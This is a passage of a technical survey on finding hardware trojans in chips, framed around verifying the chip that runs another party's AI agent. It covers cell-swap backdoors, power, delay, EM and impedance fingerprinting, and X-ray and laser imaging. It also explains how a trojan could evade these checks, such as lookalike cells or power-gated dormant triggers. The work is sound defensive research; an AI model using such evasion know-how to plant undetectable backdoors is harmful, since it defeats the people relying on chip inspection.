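To show what an attacker could do with lookalike cells, Dorschel and colleagues laid out the whole Ibex processor core in 65 nm and 28 nm versions, using the same cell libraries as the chips in the pictures. They targeted the logic that decides whether a program may perform a restricted operation. Three swaps between XNOR and XOR cells in the 65 nm version, or two between inverters and buffers in the 28 nm version, made this logic permit every request.

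Any program on such a processor could change protected settings, bypass the checks on startup software and read secret keys from protected memory. The attacker would not have to move any wires, because each replacement cell connects to the rest of the circuit at the same points as the original.

The researchers tested their designs in simulation, including the signal delays, but did not have the altered processors made. They judged how the swapped cells would look from the 2023 pictures, which already showed almost all of the cell types in the design. The backdoor consists of ordinary library cells, so there is little reason to doubt that it would work in silicon. The researchers predict that an inspector would overlook it, but no blue team has searched for this trojan on a finished chip.

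The prediction looks too strong for the 65 nm version. Dorschel and colleagues describe the swapped cells as indistinguishable, but by their own measure this library has no identical pair. If their software missed each swap half the time, as it did for the two worst pairs, and the misses were independent, it would miss all three swaps about one time in eight. At a miss rate of 20%, it would miss all three less than one time in a hundred. The inspector would still have to recognise the altered cell among thousands of false alarms. The 28 nm version is harder to catch, because inverters and buffers make up four of the identical pairs.

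### Tests that could expose the swap

Dorschel and colleagues' backdoor has no trigger, so it is always active. They acknowledge that it would become evident as soon as a program attempted a forbidden operation. A company could test for it with a short program that tries to read protected memory and reports whether the processor refuses. The company could run this program on the same chip as the counterpart's agent, if the counterpart permits it.

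Dorschel and colleagues presume that many functional tests would have difficulty detecting the change, but ordinary tests for manufacturing defects may do better than they expect. Such tests are poor at detecting added gates, but a swapped cell replaces a gate that they do exercise and computes the wrong result. A buffer in place of an inverter, for example, gives the wrong output for every input. A thorough test of the surrounding logic should detect this, provided someone independent of the attacker runs it. A customer with a finished chip may not have access to the connections the test needs.

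An attacker could try to hide the change by making it take effect only when triggered. Dorschel and colleagues say this would take many more cell replacements and a more sophisticated design. If the lookalikes are identical in the pictures, the extra replacements would not make the trojan easier to see. The trigger logic would still be hard to design, because swapping inverse cells only reverses existing signals and cannot add a counter or a capacitor. An attacker might instead choose a circuit whose errors are hard to notice, such as a random number generator.

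The other possibility is to image the chip differently. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) states that any change in a chip's function must correspond to a change in its physical structure. An XOR and an XNOR cell with identical vias must therefore differ somewhere else, perhaps in the polysilicon, the dopants or the lowest metal wires. The two cells are indistinguishable only in pictures taken from the back of the chip with a particular method.

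Dorschel and colleagues doubt that more elaborate preparation would help much. They accept that delayering the chip from the front and photographing the lowest metal layer may distinguish cells with very different functions, such as an inverter and a NOR gate that resemble each other on the 40 nm chip. But they expect little or no difference between inverse cells, such as the identical-looking pair at 90 nm, because the contacts are in the same places.

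Their argument about the metal is less convincing for inverters and buffers. A buffer normally consists of two inverters in a row, so it needs an internal connection from the first to the second that a plain inverter doesn't have. Wires can join the same contacts in different ways, so a good picture of the lowest metal layer should show this connection unless the designers made it in the polysilicon. The 2023 pictures show the cells only from the back, so they can't be used to check this.

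Dorschel and colleagues also suggest combining the pictures with dopant-sensitive imaging, power measurements and software tests, but they did not try any of these on the lookalike pairs. Dopant-sensitive imaging would help only if the cells differ in their dopants. Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2023) describe another candidate, laser logic state imaging, which can reveal dormant trojans in programmable chips, but they did not test it on these pairs either.

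Dorschel and colleagues think a human expert is unlikely to do better than the software with the existing pictures. They could see no difference between the two constant cells at 40 nm. Some of the other look-alike pairs differ slightly in structures other than the vias, but the researchers could not say whether these differences are reliable enough to identify individual cells.

### Keeping lookalikes out of a design

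Designers can remove most of this problem by not using these cells. Design software can already exclude chosen cells and build the same logic from others. For the 28 nm library, Dorschel and colleagues excluded both cells in all five identical-looking pairs. This came to nine cell types, because one buffer belongs to two pairs. Each type has eight variants, so they excluded 72 cells in total.

The cost for their 28 nm processor was tiny:

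| Property | Increase |
|---|---|
| Area | 0.013% |
| Delay | 0.047% |
| Power | 0.022% |

They expect even smaller increases in the other three libraries, which have fewer identical pairs. But they designed the Ibex core for a clock speed of only 50 MHz, so most paths have plenty of time to spare. Fast processors have much tighter timing, and losing several sizes of inverter and buffer might affect them more.

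The foundry can still put the excluded cells on the chip, but the defence works because the honest design no longer contains anything that resembles them. If an attacker replaces another cell with an excluded inverter, the via pattern won't match the cell type in the layout file, and the software can flag it. This requires the designer to compare the cells in the design with the foundry's entire library, including types the design doesn't use. A designer with access to the library's files can take the via positions from them instead of photographing a chip. The designer needs to make the comparison only once for each library.

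Excluding only the identical pairs leaves some risk, because at 28 nm several of the remaining pairs differ by about one via and the software sometimes confuses them. A cautious designer could exclude these too, with more overhead. Dorschel and colleagues would prefer that foundries fix the library itself by requiring a minimum visible difference between any two cell types. They argue that, at the very least, no two types should share a via pattern. Neither measure helps if someone has tampered with the library before the designer receives it. *LIB-TRAP* (Dharavath, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines this threat.

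Dorschel and colleagues also recommend protecting the layout file with digital signatures, restricting who can open it, and recording every change at the foundry. These controls would hinder a single dishonest employee or an outsider who intercepts the file, but they would do little if the foundry's management took part in the attack, because management controls the records.

All of this has to happen before fabrication. A company that orders a new chip can insist on a library without lookalikes, but a company that receives an existing chip from its counterpart has to accept the cells already in it. Its inspectors can still use the similarity measure to list the cells they can't identify with certainty from the pictures. For the 28 nm chip, the list would include 9,631 of the almost 1.5 million cells because they belong to identical pairs. That is few enough to examine with a slower technique,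 if someone finds one that can tell the paired cells apart. The inspectors would also need to know what each cell type computes. If the counterpart supplies a layout file with anonymized cell names, the inspectors can't tell a dangerous pair from two harmless versions of the same gate.

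## Comparing chips by power use and other electrical measurements

An inspector can run the same tests on all the unopened chips and check whether they behave electrically like the ones that were opened and found clean. Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) proposed this in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (IC stands for integrated circuit, or chip). According to Tehranipoor and Koushanfar (2010), in *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection*, Agrawal's team was the first to look for trojans in a circuit's power use.

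### From opened chips to closed ones

The procedure has four steps:

1. Inspectors pick a few chips at random, run a fixed set of tests on each and record its power use over time.
2. From these recordings they calculate a fingerprint, which describes the normal power curve and how much clean chips deviate from it.
3. They delayer the same chips and compare every layer with the original masks to confirm that the chips really were clean.
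4. They run the tests on all the other chips and reject any whose power curve deviates from the fingerprint by more than ordinary manufacturing differences would explain.

The trigger does not have to fire during the tests, because even a dormant trojan uses a little power. Lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), give the formula behind this:

P = (½ × C × V² + Q × V) × f × N + I × V

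V is the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and N the amount of switching. C is the capacitance that the gates charge when they switch, and Q is the charge that briefly flows straight from the supply to ground. I is the leakage current, which flows whether or not anything switches. A trojan whose gates never switch adds only to the leakage. Leakage makes up a larger share of total power when the clock is slow, so the inspector can measure at a fast clock speed to look for extra switching and at a slow one to look for extra leakage.

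### A small signal among chips that all differ

No two chips are exactly alike, even if they come from the same masks. Slight differences in the size and doping of their transistors make some chips use more power than others. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar divide the measured power into four parts:

measured power = normal power + measurement noise + manufacturing variation + trojan's power

Suppose a chip normally draws 100 milliwatts and a trojan adds 0.1 milliwatts. A single measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 milliwatts, and power draw varies among clean chips with a standard deviation of 5 milliwatts.

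The noise is different each time, so averaging repeated measurements of the same chip reduces it. After 10,000 repetitions it falls to 2/√10,000 = 0.02 milliwatts, a fifth of the trojan's signal. But a chip that draws 5 milliwatts too much does so in every measurement, and averaging doesn't remove this excess. The trojan therefore shifts the result by only 0.1/5 = 0.02 standard deviations. If the inspector sets a threshold that flags 1% of clean chips, it will flag about 1.05% of chips with the trojan, which makes the measurement almost useless no matter how many times it is repeated.

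Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe how Wang, Tehranipoor and Plusquellic tried to make small trojans measurable by adding up the charge a chip draws over many tests. The trojan's contribution grows with every test until an instrument can detect it. But the extra charge drawn by a clean chip with leaky transistors grows at the same rate, so the method mainly overcomes the limits of the instrument.

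### Comparing moments within the same power curve

Agrawal and colleagues used patterns in manufacturing variation. A chip with leaky transistors tends to draw more power throughout a test, while a trojan may draw extra power only at certain moments.

In the example above, suppose the trojan draws its 0.1 milliwatts only in the first half of the test. The inspector can subtract the second half from the first, which cancels any excess common to both. Clean chips might still vary in this result, with a standard deviation of 0.02 milliwatts. Noise in the two averages adds about 0.028, for a combined standard deviation of 0.035. The trojan now shifts the result by 2.9 standard deviations, so the inspector catches about 71% of altered chips with the same 1% false positive rate. Taking more measurements also helps again, and raising the number from 10,000 to 100,000 increases the detection rate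 to about 99%.

A real power curve has thousands of points, and nobody knows in advance which to subtract. Agrawal and colleagues used the Karhunen-Loève expansion, which calculates the patterns in which clean chips vary and ranks them from strongest to weakest. The strongest might be a rise or fall of the whole curve. The inspector ignores the strong patterns and examines each chip along the weak ones, where clean chips are nearly identical and a small trojan can stand out. This fails if the trojan's power rises and falls with the rest of the chip's, because the inspector then discards the trojan's signal along with the variation.

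### What the fingerprints could detect

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on simulated circuits for two ciphers, AES and RSA. They added trojans triggered by a clock counter or by a comparator that detects a particular value. The trojans took up between 0.01% and 10% of the circuit, and the manufacturing variation was up to 2%, 5% or 7.5% in either direction. Simply comparing power curves was not sensitive enough to detect the small trojans, but with the expansion, the researchers could detect trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. Dubrova and colleagues later gave the same range as the typical limit of side-channel analysis.

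The simulated power curves had no measurement noise. Agrawal and colleagues argued that averaging would remove such noise from real measurements, which is reasonable for a small circuit on a laboratory bench. Manufacturing variation is a harder problem. In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, Jin and Makris (2008) judged that the power-curve method works when the trojan is fairly large and the variation fairly low. They expected variation as high as 7.5% in the newer processes of the time.

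The detection limit also scales with the size of the circuit, so larger chips can hide larger trojans. A ten-thousandth of the transistors in Nvidia's Rubin is about 34 million, enough for a whole processor. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged that finding smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changing how chips are designed. An inspector can reduce the background power use by running one part of the chip at a time, but the idle parts still leak current.

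Trippel and colleagues explain that side-channel methods rely on the trigger having many gates, while functional tests rely on it being easy to set off. A2 is both small and hard to set off, so using the two methods together can still miss it. Its trigger draws at most half a microwatt, which is one part in two billion of the power drawn by a one-kilowatt processor.

An attacker can also reduce the leakage of a larger trojan with power gating, a standard way to save energy by disconnecting idle circuits from the supply. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan (2014) designed such a trojan and showed that it can escape advanced side-channel fingerprinting while dormant.

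### Timing individual paths

A signal's delay depends only on the gates and wires along its path, so the size of the rest of the chip affects it much less than it affects total power. Even a trojan that only monitors a wire slows the signal on it, because the trojan's input adds to the load on the wire. Another set of University of New Mexico slides, *HOST Hardware Trojans II* (2018), compares this to the observer effect in physics.

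Jin and Makris simulated a circuit for DES, an older cipher, with an area equal to 3,147 NAND gates. They ran 163 tests and timed all 64 outputs in each, which gave 10,432 delays per chip. For each output, they reduced a chip's 163 delays to three numbers, plotted these as a point in three-dimensional space, and drew the smallest convex shape that enclosed the points of 990 clean chips. A chip passed only if its point lay inside or close to the shape for all 64 outputs.

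They used 200 simulated chips for each of four trojans, with delays varying by up to 7.5% in either direction:

| Trojan | Share of circuit area | Chips detected |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator near the input | 0.13% | 100% |
| Comparator in the middle | 0.13% | 100% |
| Comparator near the output | 0.13% | 100% |
| Counter | 0.76% | 36% |

The counter was six times as large as a comparator but much harder to detect. Each comparator adds a gate that the signal has to pass through even when the trojan is dormant, while the counter only monitors a wire. Jin and Makris do not give a false positive rate, which makes the perfect scores hard to judge. The method also needs more reference chips than power fingerprinting. If a company did need 990, it would have to destroy them all to confirm they were clean.

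On real chips, the delay must also be large enough to measure. A2 slows the wire it monitors by about 1.2 picoseconds, but an on-chip timer described in the University of New Mexico slides has a resolution of about 25 picoseconds. Exurville, Fournier and colleagues measured delays without a built-in timer, in an AES circuit on programmable chips, whose circuit the user loads after manufacture. They used a tool that disturbs the clock to find the delay associated with each output bit, and they also studied how the delays vary between chips. A company could use this approach on an existing type of chip only if it can control the chip's clock precisely enough.

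The attacker can also choose paths where a delay causes no errors. *LASCA*, a paper on delay analysis, explains that designers allow for the worst possible voltage drop, although most paths experience a much smaller one. Most signals therefore arrive well before they are needed. A trojan can use up some of this spare time, and the chip would still pass an ordinary test that only checks whether data arrives in time.

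### Radio emission, reflections and impedance

Currents in a chip produce electromagnetic fields, which an inspector can measure with a small probe close to the surface. The probe mostly picks up signals from directly beneath it, so a trojan has to stand out against only part of the chip's activity. In one experiment on a set of programmable chips, the detection rate exceeded 95% for trojans larger than 1.7% of the circuit, but the A2 trojan took up less than 0.08% of its chip. Thummala and colleagues chose to measure power partly because electromagnetic readings depend on the exact position of the probe and are harder to repeat outside a laboratory.

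A dormant trojan emits very little, but it still changes how the chip responds to an outside signal. Nguyen, Cheng, Prvulovic and Zajić (2019) directed a radio signal at a chip and measured the reflection, or backscattering. As transistors switch, they change the chip's impedance, its resistance to alternating current, which changes the reflection. A dormant trojan's connections also alter the reflection slightly. The researchers took reference measurements from one programmable chip and tested nine others. They detected several dormant trojans in every measurement, without false positives.

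Mosavirik, Monfared, Safa and Tajik (2023) measured impedance more directly. They sent high-frequency signals into a chip's power supply network and recorded the reflected signal at each frequency. On 28 nm programmable chips, they could detect dormant trojans and even changes in the placement and wiring of the existing circuit.

These results are stronger than those from simulated power curves because the measurements include real noise and real differences between chips. But trojans are easier to detect in programmable chips than in custom ones. Their circuits use large configurable blocks and long switchable wires, so a trojan of a few gates occupies much more silicon than it would in a custom chip. The researchers also had a reliable reference because they loaded both the clean and the altered circuits themselves.

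### Work from 2025 and 2026

In a January 2026 study, Thummala and colleagues propose using equipment outside the chip to check every incoming part quickly. They recorded the power use of a small microcontroller while it ran AES and used the recordings to train a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces imitation power curves and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. The second network then scores new recordings by how unusual they look.

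The researchers did not alter any hardware. They imitated tampering by loading different programs onto the same microcontroller, with these results:

| Change to the program | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| All four changes together | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| Extra calculation for certain inputs | 100% | 100% |
| Delay after encryption | 99.8% | 99.8% |
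| One wrong bit in the output | 52.6% | 70.1% |
| Hidden command that the test did not use | 0% | 0% |

The 93.2% is a share of recordings from one device in one session, although the paper describes it as a share of tampered devices. The test therefore included no manufacturing variation, which has been the main obstacle since 2007. The changes were also far larger than those a stealthy trojan would make, since an extra loop in a program keeps much of the processor busy for many clock cycles.

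For the hidden command, Thummala and colleagues report a score of 0 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. They describe this result as no better than chance, and explain that the method covers only the parts of a program that run during the test. But taken literally, a score of 0 means that every recording with the hidden command looked more normal than every clean one, a perfect separation in the wrong direction. The two sets may have differed for an unrelated reason, such as a gradual change in the equipment between them. If so, the same effect could have influenced the other results.

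The method would also need regular upkeep. A model trained on one type of chip and one program does not work for another, and a change to the firmware, clock or voltage may require new reference recordings. The company and its counterpart would have to agree on a fixed test program and run it separately from the agent's normal work. A false alarm would do little harm if the counterpart could use another chip. But if the counterpart insisted on that particular chip, the company could not settle the question by delayering it, since that would destroy it.

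Other recent papers try to analyze the signal better. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) treats the power recording as a continuous curve, which helps when samples are noisy or unevenly spaced. Its method distinguishes clean chips from those with dormant or active trojans, though the paper acknowledges that manufacturing variation can mask the changes. *PATCH-FFT* (2026) looks for dormant trojans in the frequencies that make up the signal. Better software can extract more from a recording, but it cannot recover a difference smaller than the variation left after every useful comparison. Nobody appears to have shown that such methods can find a trojan as small as A2, or a few hundred transistors with altered dopants, on a large custom chip.

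### When the reference contains the trojan

A fingerprint shows only how a chip compares with the reference chips. If a trojan is in the masks, the reference chips contain it too, so its power use becomes part of the normal pattern and all the remaining chips match it.

To find clean reference chips without destroying any, Wang, Tehranipoor and Plusquellic proposed testing several chips thoroughly and trusting them if the results agree. This works only if, as they assumed, the attacker alters some chips and leaves others alone.

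Agrawal and colleagues delayer the reference chips and examine them under a microscope to check for trojans, so their fingerprint is only as trustworthy as that examination. An inspector who checks only the shapes of wires and transistors would accept chips with Becker and colleagues' dopant trojan, and one who photographs the cells only from the back might accept the lookalike cells of Dorschel and colleagues. Either trojan would then become part of the fingerprint, and measuring more chips would not reveal it.

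Imaging and fingerprinting can complement each other. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar point out that destroying some chips does not guarantee that the rest are clean, especially if the attacker altered only a portion of them. Fingerprinting addresses this case because an altered chip may differ from a clean reference. For the company in the opening example, fingerprinting is most useful against a counterpart that offers clean chips for inspection but runs its agent on a different kind. It would probably be easy to detect a substitute chip with a different design this way, but a chip that differs from the samples only by a trojan like A2 would probably pass.

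### References from simulation

If the layout file is trustworthy, engineers can use it to simulate how a clean chip should behave. This reference cannot contain a trojan that the foundry added later, even one that a microscope could not reveal. But the simulation describes an ideal chip, and every real chip deviates from it.

According to the University of New Mexico slides, Ismari, Lamech and colleagues (2016) used a built-in timer to measure the delay of the same path on many chips, corrected for known differences and compared the average with a single simulation. Random variation tends to cancel in the average, while the effect of a trojan present in every chip remains. The method therefore works best when every chip contains the trojan, which is when an ordinary fingerprint fails.

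Averaging can require many chips, however. In the earlier example, total power varied by 5 milliwatts between chips and the trojan added 0.1. Reducing the variation to 0.05 milliwatts would mean averaging over 10,000 chips, and the simulation would have to be accurate to better than one part in a thousand. Some variation would not cancel, because chips made at the same time may all be slightly faster or slower than the design predicts. The average could also easily miss a trojan in only one of the chips.

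Engineers can measure small test structures on the wafer to see how a production run turned out, then adjust the simulation to match. But the foundry also makes these structures, and it normally supplies the transistor models the simulation uses. A dishonest foundry could alter either the structures or the models so that the trojan's effect looks like ordinary variation.

### Comparing parts of one chip

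An inspector can also use one part of a chip as the reference for another. Both parts went through production together, so they share much of their manufacturing variation.

Aarestad, Acharyya and colleagues (2010) compared the currents drawn by 45 real chips made in IBM's 65 nm process. Each chip had an array about half a millimetre wide, with 4,000 test cells and a power connection at each corner. To imitate a dormant trojan, the researchers could switch on a transistor in the array that drew extra current. They plotted the current at one corner against the current at another. Chips with high leakage drew more at both corners, so the points for clean chips lay close to a straight line. A trojan nearer one corner drew more of its current there, which moved the chip's point away from the line.

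The researchers imitated trojans at nine positions and ten levels of current on every chip, 4,050 cases in all. They detected more of these trojans after using additional circuits on the chip to correct for differences in the resistance of the power connections. The experiment measured real manufacturing variation in custom silicon, but its smallest imitation trojan drew 8 microamperes, or about 7 microwatts at the chip's 0.9-volt supply. That is 14 times the maximum for A2's trigger. A processor the size of Rubin would also have far more background current than the small test array.

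According to Tehranipoor and Koushanfar's survey, Alkabani and Koushanfar proposed estimating the properties of each gate separately. Each test uses a different combination of gates and gives one equation for the total power or delay. With enough tests, the inspector can solve for each gate's contribution on that chip. The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of gates. This is manageable for a small circuit, but a chip with a billion gates would require at least a billion equations.

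A chip can also be compared with itself at different times. If it repeats the same operation from the same starting point, it should draw nearly the same current. If it contains a trojan with a counter, the counter may have advanced between runs and changed the current, but a trojan without memory would behave the same way both times.

*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) rejects golden chips as impractical in global supply chains. It clusters electromagnetic measurements statistically and looks for signs of a second cluster, which could come from a trojan that was active during only some of the measurements. This method requires the trigger to fire during testing. A trojan that is always active would not split the measurements this way, so *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) and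 its follow-up, *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026), look for features of the signal itself that might reveal the trojan.

Comparisons within a chip are less convincing if the attacker expects them. AI processors suit this method because they contain many copies of the same computing unit, but a foundry that adds a trojan to every copy removes the difference the inspector is looking for. The inspector would then need to compare the chip with a simulation.

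A dopant trojan would be hard to detect even with a perfect reference. Dubrova and colleagues think the one in Becker and colleagues' random number generator affects too few transistors for side-channel analysis to detect. They did not measure the effect, however, and the number of transistors may understate it. The trojan fixes bits that should change regularly, so the generator probably uses slightly less power than it should. A probe directly above the generator might detect this if the inspector knew how much power a clean one should use. To calculate that, the company would need the generator's full design from its counterpart, and a layout file with anonymized cells would not be enough.

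## Imaging a chip without destroying it

If an inspector could image the chip that will run the counterpart's agent without damaging it, nobody would have to infer its condition from a sample of other chips. This would require a method that resolves single cells, covers the whole chip and leaves it working, and no published method does all three. X-rays give the finest detail, and infrared light is the easiest to use on a chip that has to keep working.

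### Computing an image from scattered X-rays

X-rays can pass through metal and silicon, but it is hard to make lenses that focus them sharply enough to show a chip's smallest wires. Ptychography instead calculates the image from how the chip scatters the beam. It needs coherent X-rays, whose waves travel in step like those of a laser. The usual source is a synchrotron, a building-sized machine that accelerates electrons almost to the speed of light and bends their path with magnets, which makes them emit X-rays.

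Levi and Aeppli (2022), in *The Naked Chip*, explain the principle with two tiny objects in the beam. Waves scattered by the two objects reinforce each other in some directions and cancel in others, so bright and dark bands appear on a distant detector. The distance between bright bands is

s = λ × L / d

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance to the detector and d the distance between the objects. Levi and Aeppli's team first used a wavelength of 0.21 nanometres and a detector about 7 metres away. Objects a micrometre apart would then produce bands 1.5 millimetres apart, and objects 13 nanometres apart would produce bands 11 centimetres apart. Small details scatter X-rays further from the centre, so a larger detector can record finer detail.

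The bands show how far apart the objects are but not where they are, because moving both together does not change the bands. If the objects sit inside a slit, waves from the slit interfere with waves from the objects, and the combined pattern changes when the objects move. In a real scan, the edge of the beam acts as the slit. The beam illuminates one spot after another, each about 2 micrometres wide and overlapping its neighbours, so every part of the chip contributes to several patterns. Software searches for the structure that best fits all of them. Views from many angles then give a three-dimensional image.

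### From a cut-out cylinder to a tilted chip

In *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits* (2017), Mirko Holler and co-workers applied this method to an Intel Pentium processor made with a 22 nm process and resolved details down to 14.6 nanometres. The narrowest wires in the image were about 45 nanometres wide, according to Robinson's *Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution* (2017). But the X-rays had to cross the sample from the side, and a whole chip is far too thick in that direction, so the researchers removed the processor's package and cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide, which ruined the processor.

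In 2019 the team introduced laminography, which makes this cut unnecessary. The chip lies at an angle to the beam and rotates about an axis perpendicular to its surface, so the X-rays always take a short, slanting path through it. *Chip Scan* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2020) describes an instrument that can hold a chip up to 1.2 centimetres square, take a coarse overview and then zoom in on any part.

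They also tested whether the images could reveal a mismatch with the layout file. Like the red team at Bochum, they changed the file instead of the chip, replacing a small piece of the lowest metal layer with a false wire pattern. Their software found the mismatch in X-ray data from a 16 nm chip. This was a demonstration rather than a blind search, and it gives no false negative or false positive rate.

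Tomas Aidukas and co-workers improved the resolution to 4 nanometres, on a chip from a 7 nm process (Physics Today, 2024). A slight wobble of the beam had blurred long exposures, so they took bursts of short ones and corrected for the movement. However, they went back to cutting out a sample, which was less than 5 micrometres wide according to EPFL's *X-ray world record*.

| Experiment | Resolution | Region imaged | Scan time |
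|---|---|---|---|
| Laminography, overview (2019) | 500 nm | 300 × 300 µm | 30 hours |
| Laminography, close-up (2019) | 19 nm | 40 µm across | 60 hours |
| Cut-out sample (2024) | 4 nm | less than 5 µm across | 40 hours |

The scan times Levi and Aeppli measured do not support their claim that their technique can map all the wiring of even the most advanced processors in somewhat more than a day. At the rate of the close-up scan, an 800 mm² die would take about 4,400 years. At the rate of the overview scan, it would take 30 years, and the scan's 500-nanometre resolution would blur most of the lower wiring.

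Better X-ray sources and optics could eventually supply 10,000 times as many useful X-rays. Holler and colleagues predict that an inspector could then image a square millimetre at 50-nanometre resolution in less than 30 hours. At that rate, 800 mm² would still take up to 2.7 years, and the lowest wires of a current processor can be closer together than 50 nanometres. Improvements since that prediction have been smaller. The Swiss synchrotron's upgrade could in theory cut the time for the 4-nanometre image from 40 hours to one. ASNT's *New X-Ray Microscope Cuts 3D Imaging Time* describes an instrument at Brookhaven National Laboratory that produces images with a resolution finer than 10 nanometres in about an hour, 20 times as fast as its predecessor.

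Aidukas and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that the method is still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They want to speed it up by using the regular, layered structure of chips, which should also reduce the radiation dose. Until then, an inspector could use laminography to examine a few places, such as the circuit around a privilege bit.

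### Whether the chip still works

Nobody appears to have imaged a whole working chip at this level of detail and then shown that it still worked. Levi and Aeppli describe laminography as harmless to the chip, but neither they nor Holler and colleagues report switching a chip on after imaging it. Aidukas and colleagues list imaging a chip in operation as a future possibility.

One risk is damaging the chip while preparing it for imaging. The X-rays penetrate only about 30 micrometres, while the silicon of a finished chip is often several hundred micrometres thick, so a technician would have to remove the package, grind away most of the silicon and later reconnect the chip. The grinding need not damage the circuit, which occupies only a thin layer at the surface, but the chip could easily crack.

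The X-rays can also damage the chip. Holler and colleagues discuss radiation mainly because a strong dose can deform the sample and blur the image. Lower doses could damage a working chip, since X-rays can leave electric charge trapped in the insulation around a transistor and change the voltage at which it switches. An inspector would need to test spare chips of a given type to find out how much radiation that type tolerates.

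### X-ray microscopes for an ordinary laboratory

Commercial laboratory systems usually resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, which is too coarse for most of a modern chip's wiring. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports a resolution of 75–80 nanometres with a modified electron microscope at NIST. The microscope's electron beam strikes a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip and produces X-rays in a spot less than 100 nanometres wide. The X-rays spread out through the circuit and cast its shadow on a detector. The circuit is about 10 micrometres from the source and the detector is 256 millimetres away, so the shadow is magnified about 25,000 times.

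Fonseca and colleagues scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours. Scanning the same region with an earlier detector had taken more than 200 hours, and the new one could have produced a comparable image in less than two. The system clearly showed wires 160 nanometres wide. The researchers expect their next version to resolve details half as large as the current one can, though its resolution would still be much coarser than that of the synchrotrons.

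According to NIST, the system can image an entire chip without breaking it into pieces, whereas commercial tabletop systems need a small cylinder cut from the chip. But preparing the chip for imaging still ruins it. Fonseca and colleagues ground the silicon down to 8.6 micrometres and removed all but six of the circuit's layers. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022), which describes a detector for this kind of system, states that the chip stops working, but calls the method non-destructive because the measurement can be repeated. Being able to repeat the measurement is useful to a laboratory studying a sample, but it doesn't help a company that needs to use the chip afterwards.

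### Reading transistors with a laser

Laser logic state imaging shows which transistors are switched on, rather than the shapes of the wires. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a laser can reach the transistors through the back of the chip. How much light they reflect depends partly on the electric charges inside them.

An operator stops the chip's clock, so that every signal keeps its value, and then makes the supply voltage rise and fall slightly at a fixed frequency. In transistors that are switched on, the charge rises and falls with the voltage, and so does the amount of laser light they reflect. As the laser scans the chip, a filter keeps only the part of the reflected light that varies at that frequency, so transistors that are on look different from those that are off. A trojan's gates are connected to the same supply, so they appear in the image even if the trigger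 never fires.

Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (*Trojan Awakener*, 2021) tested this on three programmable chips, two made on 28 nm processes and one on a 20 nm process. They varied a supply voltage of about 1 volt by 0.15 to 0.2 volts, roughly 80,000 times a second. For each test, they took one image of the original circuit and another after a change, then subtracted one from the other. On all three chips, the difference revealed changes to a single lookup table, a small memory that a programmable chip uses in place of a gate. On one of the 28 nm chips, they also detected a change in a signal's route.

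They loaded two standard test trojans onto the same 28 nm chip, one with six extra gates and one with a 15-state counter. Both showed up clearly, while two images of the same clean circuit showed no clear differences. These results are stronger than most fingerprinting methods have achieved on such small changes. But each test compared two configurations of one device, so the differences between individual chips that hamper power measurements could not affect the results. The researchers also knew what they had changed and kept the rest of the circuit in place.

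The laser spot was about 1 micrometre wide, much wider than a transistor at 28 nanometres. It moved in steps of a few nanometres, however, so each transistor affected many overlapping measurements. The usual estimate for the smallest distance an optical system can resolve is

R = 0.5 × λ / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With a wavelength of 1.3 micrometres and an aperture of 0.71, R is 0.92 micrometres. A special lens placed directly on the silicon can reduce it to about 0.25, and Intel has used the method on single inverters in a 14 nm test chip.

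The circuit board needed more preparation than the chips. Boards carry capacitors that smooth changes in the supply voltage, and this smoothing would cancel the signal. Krachenfels and colleagues removed the larger capacitors and, on two of the three boards, supplied the voltage from outside. A board in normal use needs those capacitors, so the researchers suggest adding switches to disconnect them during an inspection. The company would therefore need the counterpart to provide a suitable board.

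### Comparing the laser image with the layout

Krachenfels and colleagues used a clean chip as their reference. In *Trojan-D2* (2023), Parvin, Goli and colleagues proposed calculating the reference from the layout file instead. They also argued that programmable chips are a poor model for foundry trojans, because design software may arrange the whole circuit differently each time it runs. On a custom chip, an attacker would probably leave most of the circuit where it was.

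Parvin and colleagues added three small trojans to the layout of a simple 28 nm processor. One trojan made the arithmetic unit output zero when a certain prime number appeared, another reset the program counter and the third corrupted the registers, both on the same trigger. Each took up less than 0.1% of the chip's area. They calculated how much light every transistor would reflect in the clean and altered layouts, and subtracting one image from the other revealed the extra gates.

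Both images came from simulation, although some captions refer to a fabricated chip. The researchers gave every switched-on transistor of the same type the same brightness, so the images contained no noise or manufacturing variation. They also assumed a lens with an aperture of 3.5, which gives a resolution of about 0.19 micrometres, five times as fine as that of Krachenfels and colleagues. The study shows that the comparison works in principle, but not how often it would work on real chips.

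A real comparison also requires knowing how brightly each type of transistor reflects. Parvin and colleagues suggest placing single reference transistors around the chip and measuring those. This would help correct for manufacturing variation, but the designer would have to include the transistors from the start, and the foundry under suspicion would make them.

Parvin and colleagues estimate that a real scan of their processor core, about 60 by 60 micrometres, would take minutes to a few hours. An 800 mm² die is about 220,000 times as large. One microscope would need about two years to scan the die at five minutes per core-sized area, or 25 years at an hour each. Like laminography, the method is more realistic for selected circuits than for a whole AI processor.

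### An infrared camera behind the chip

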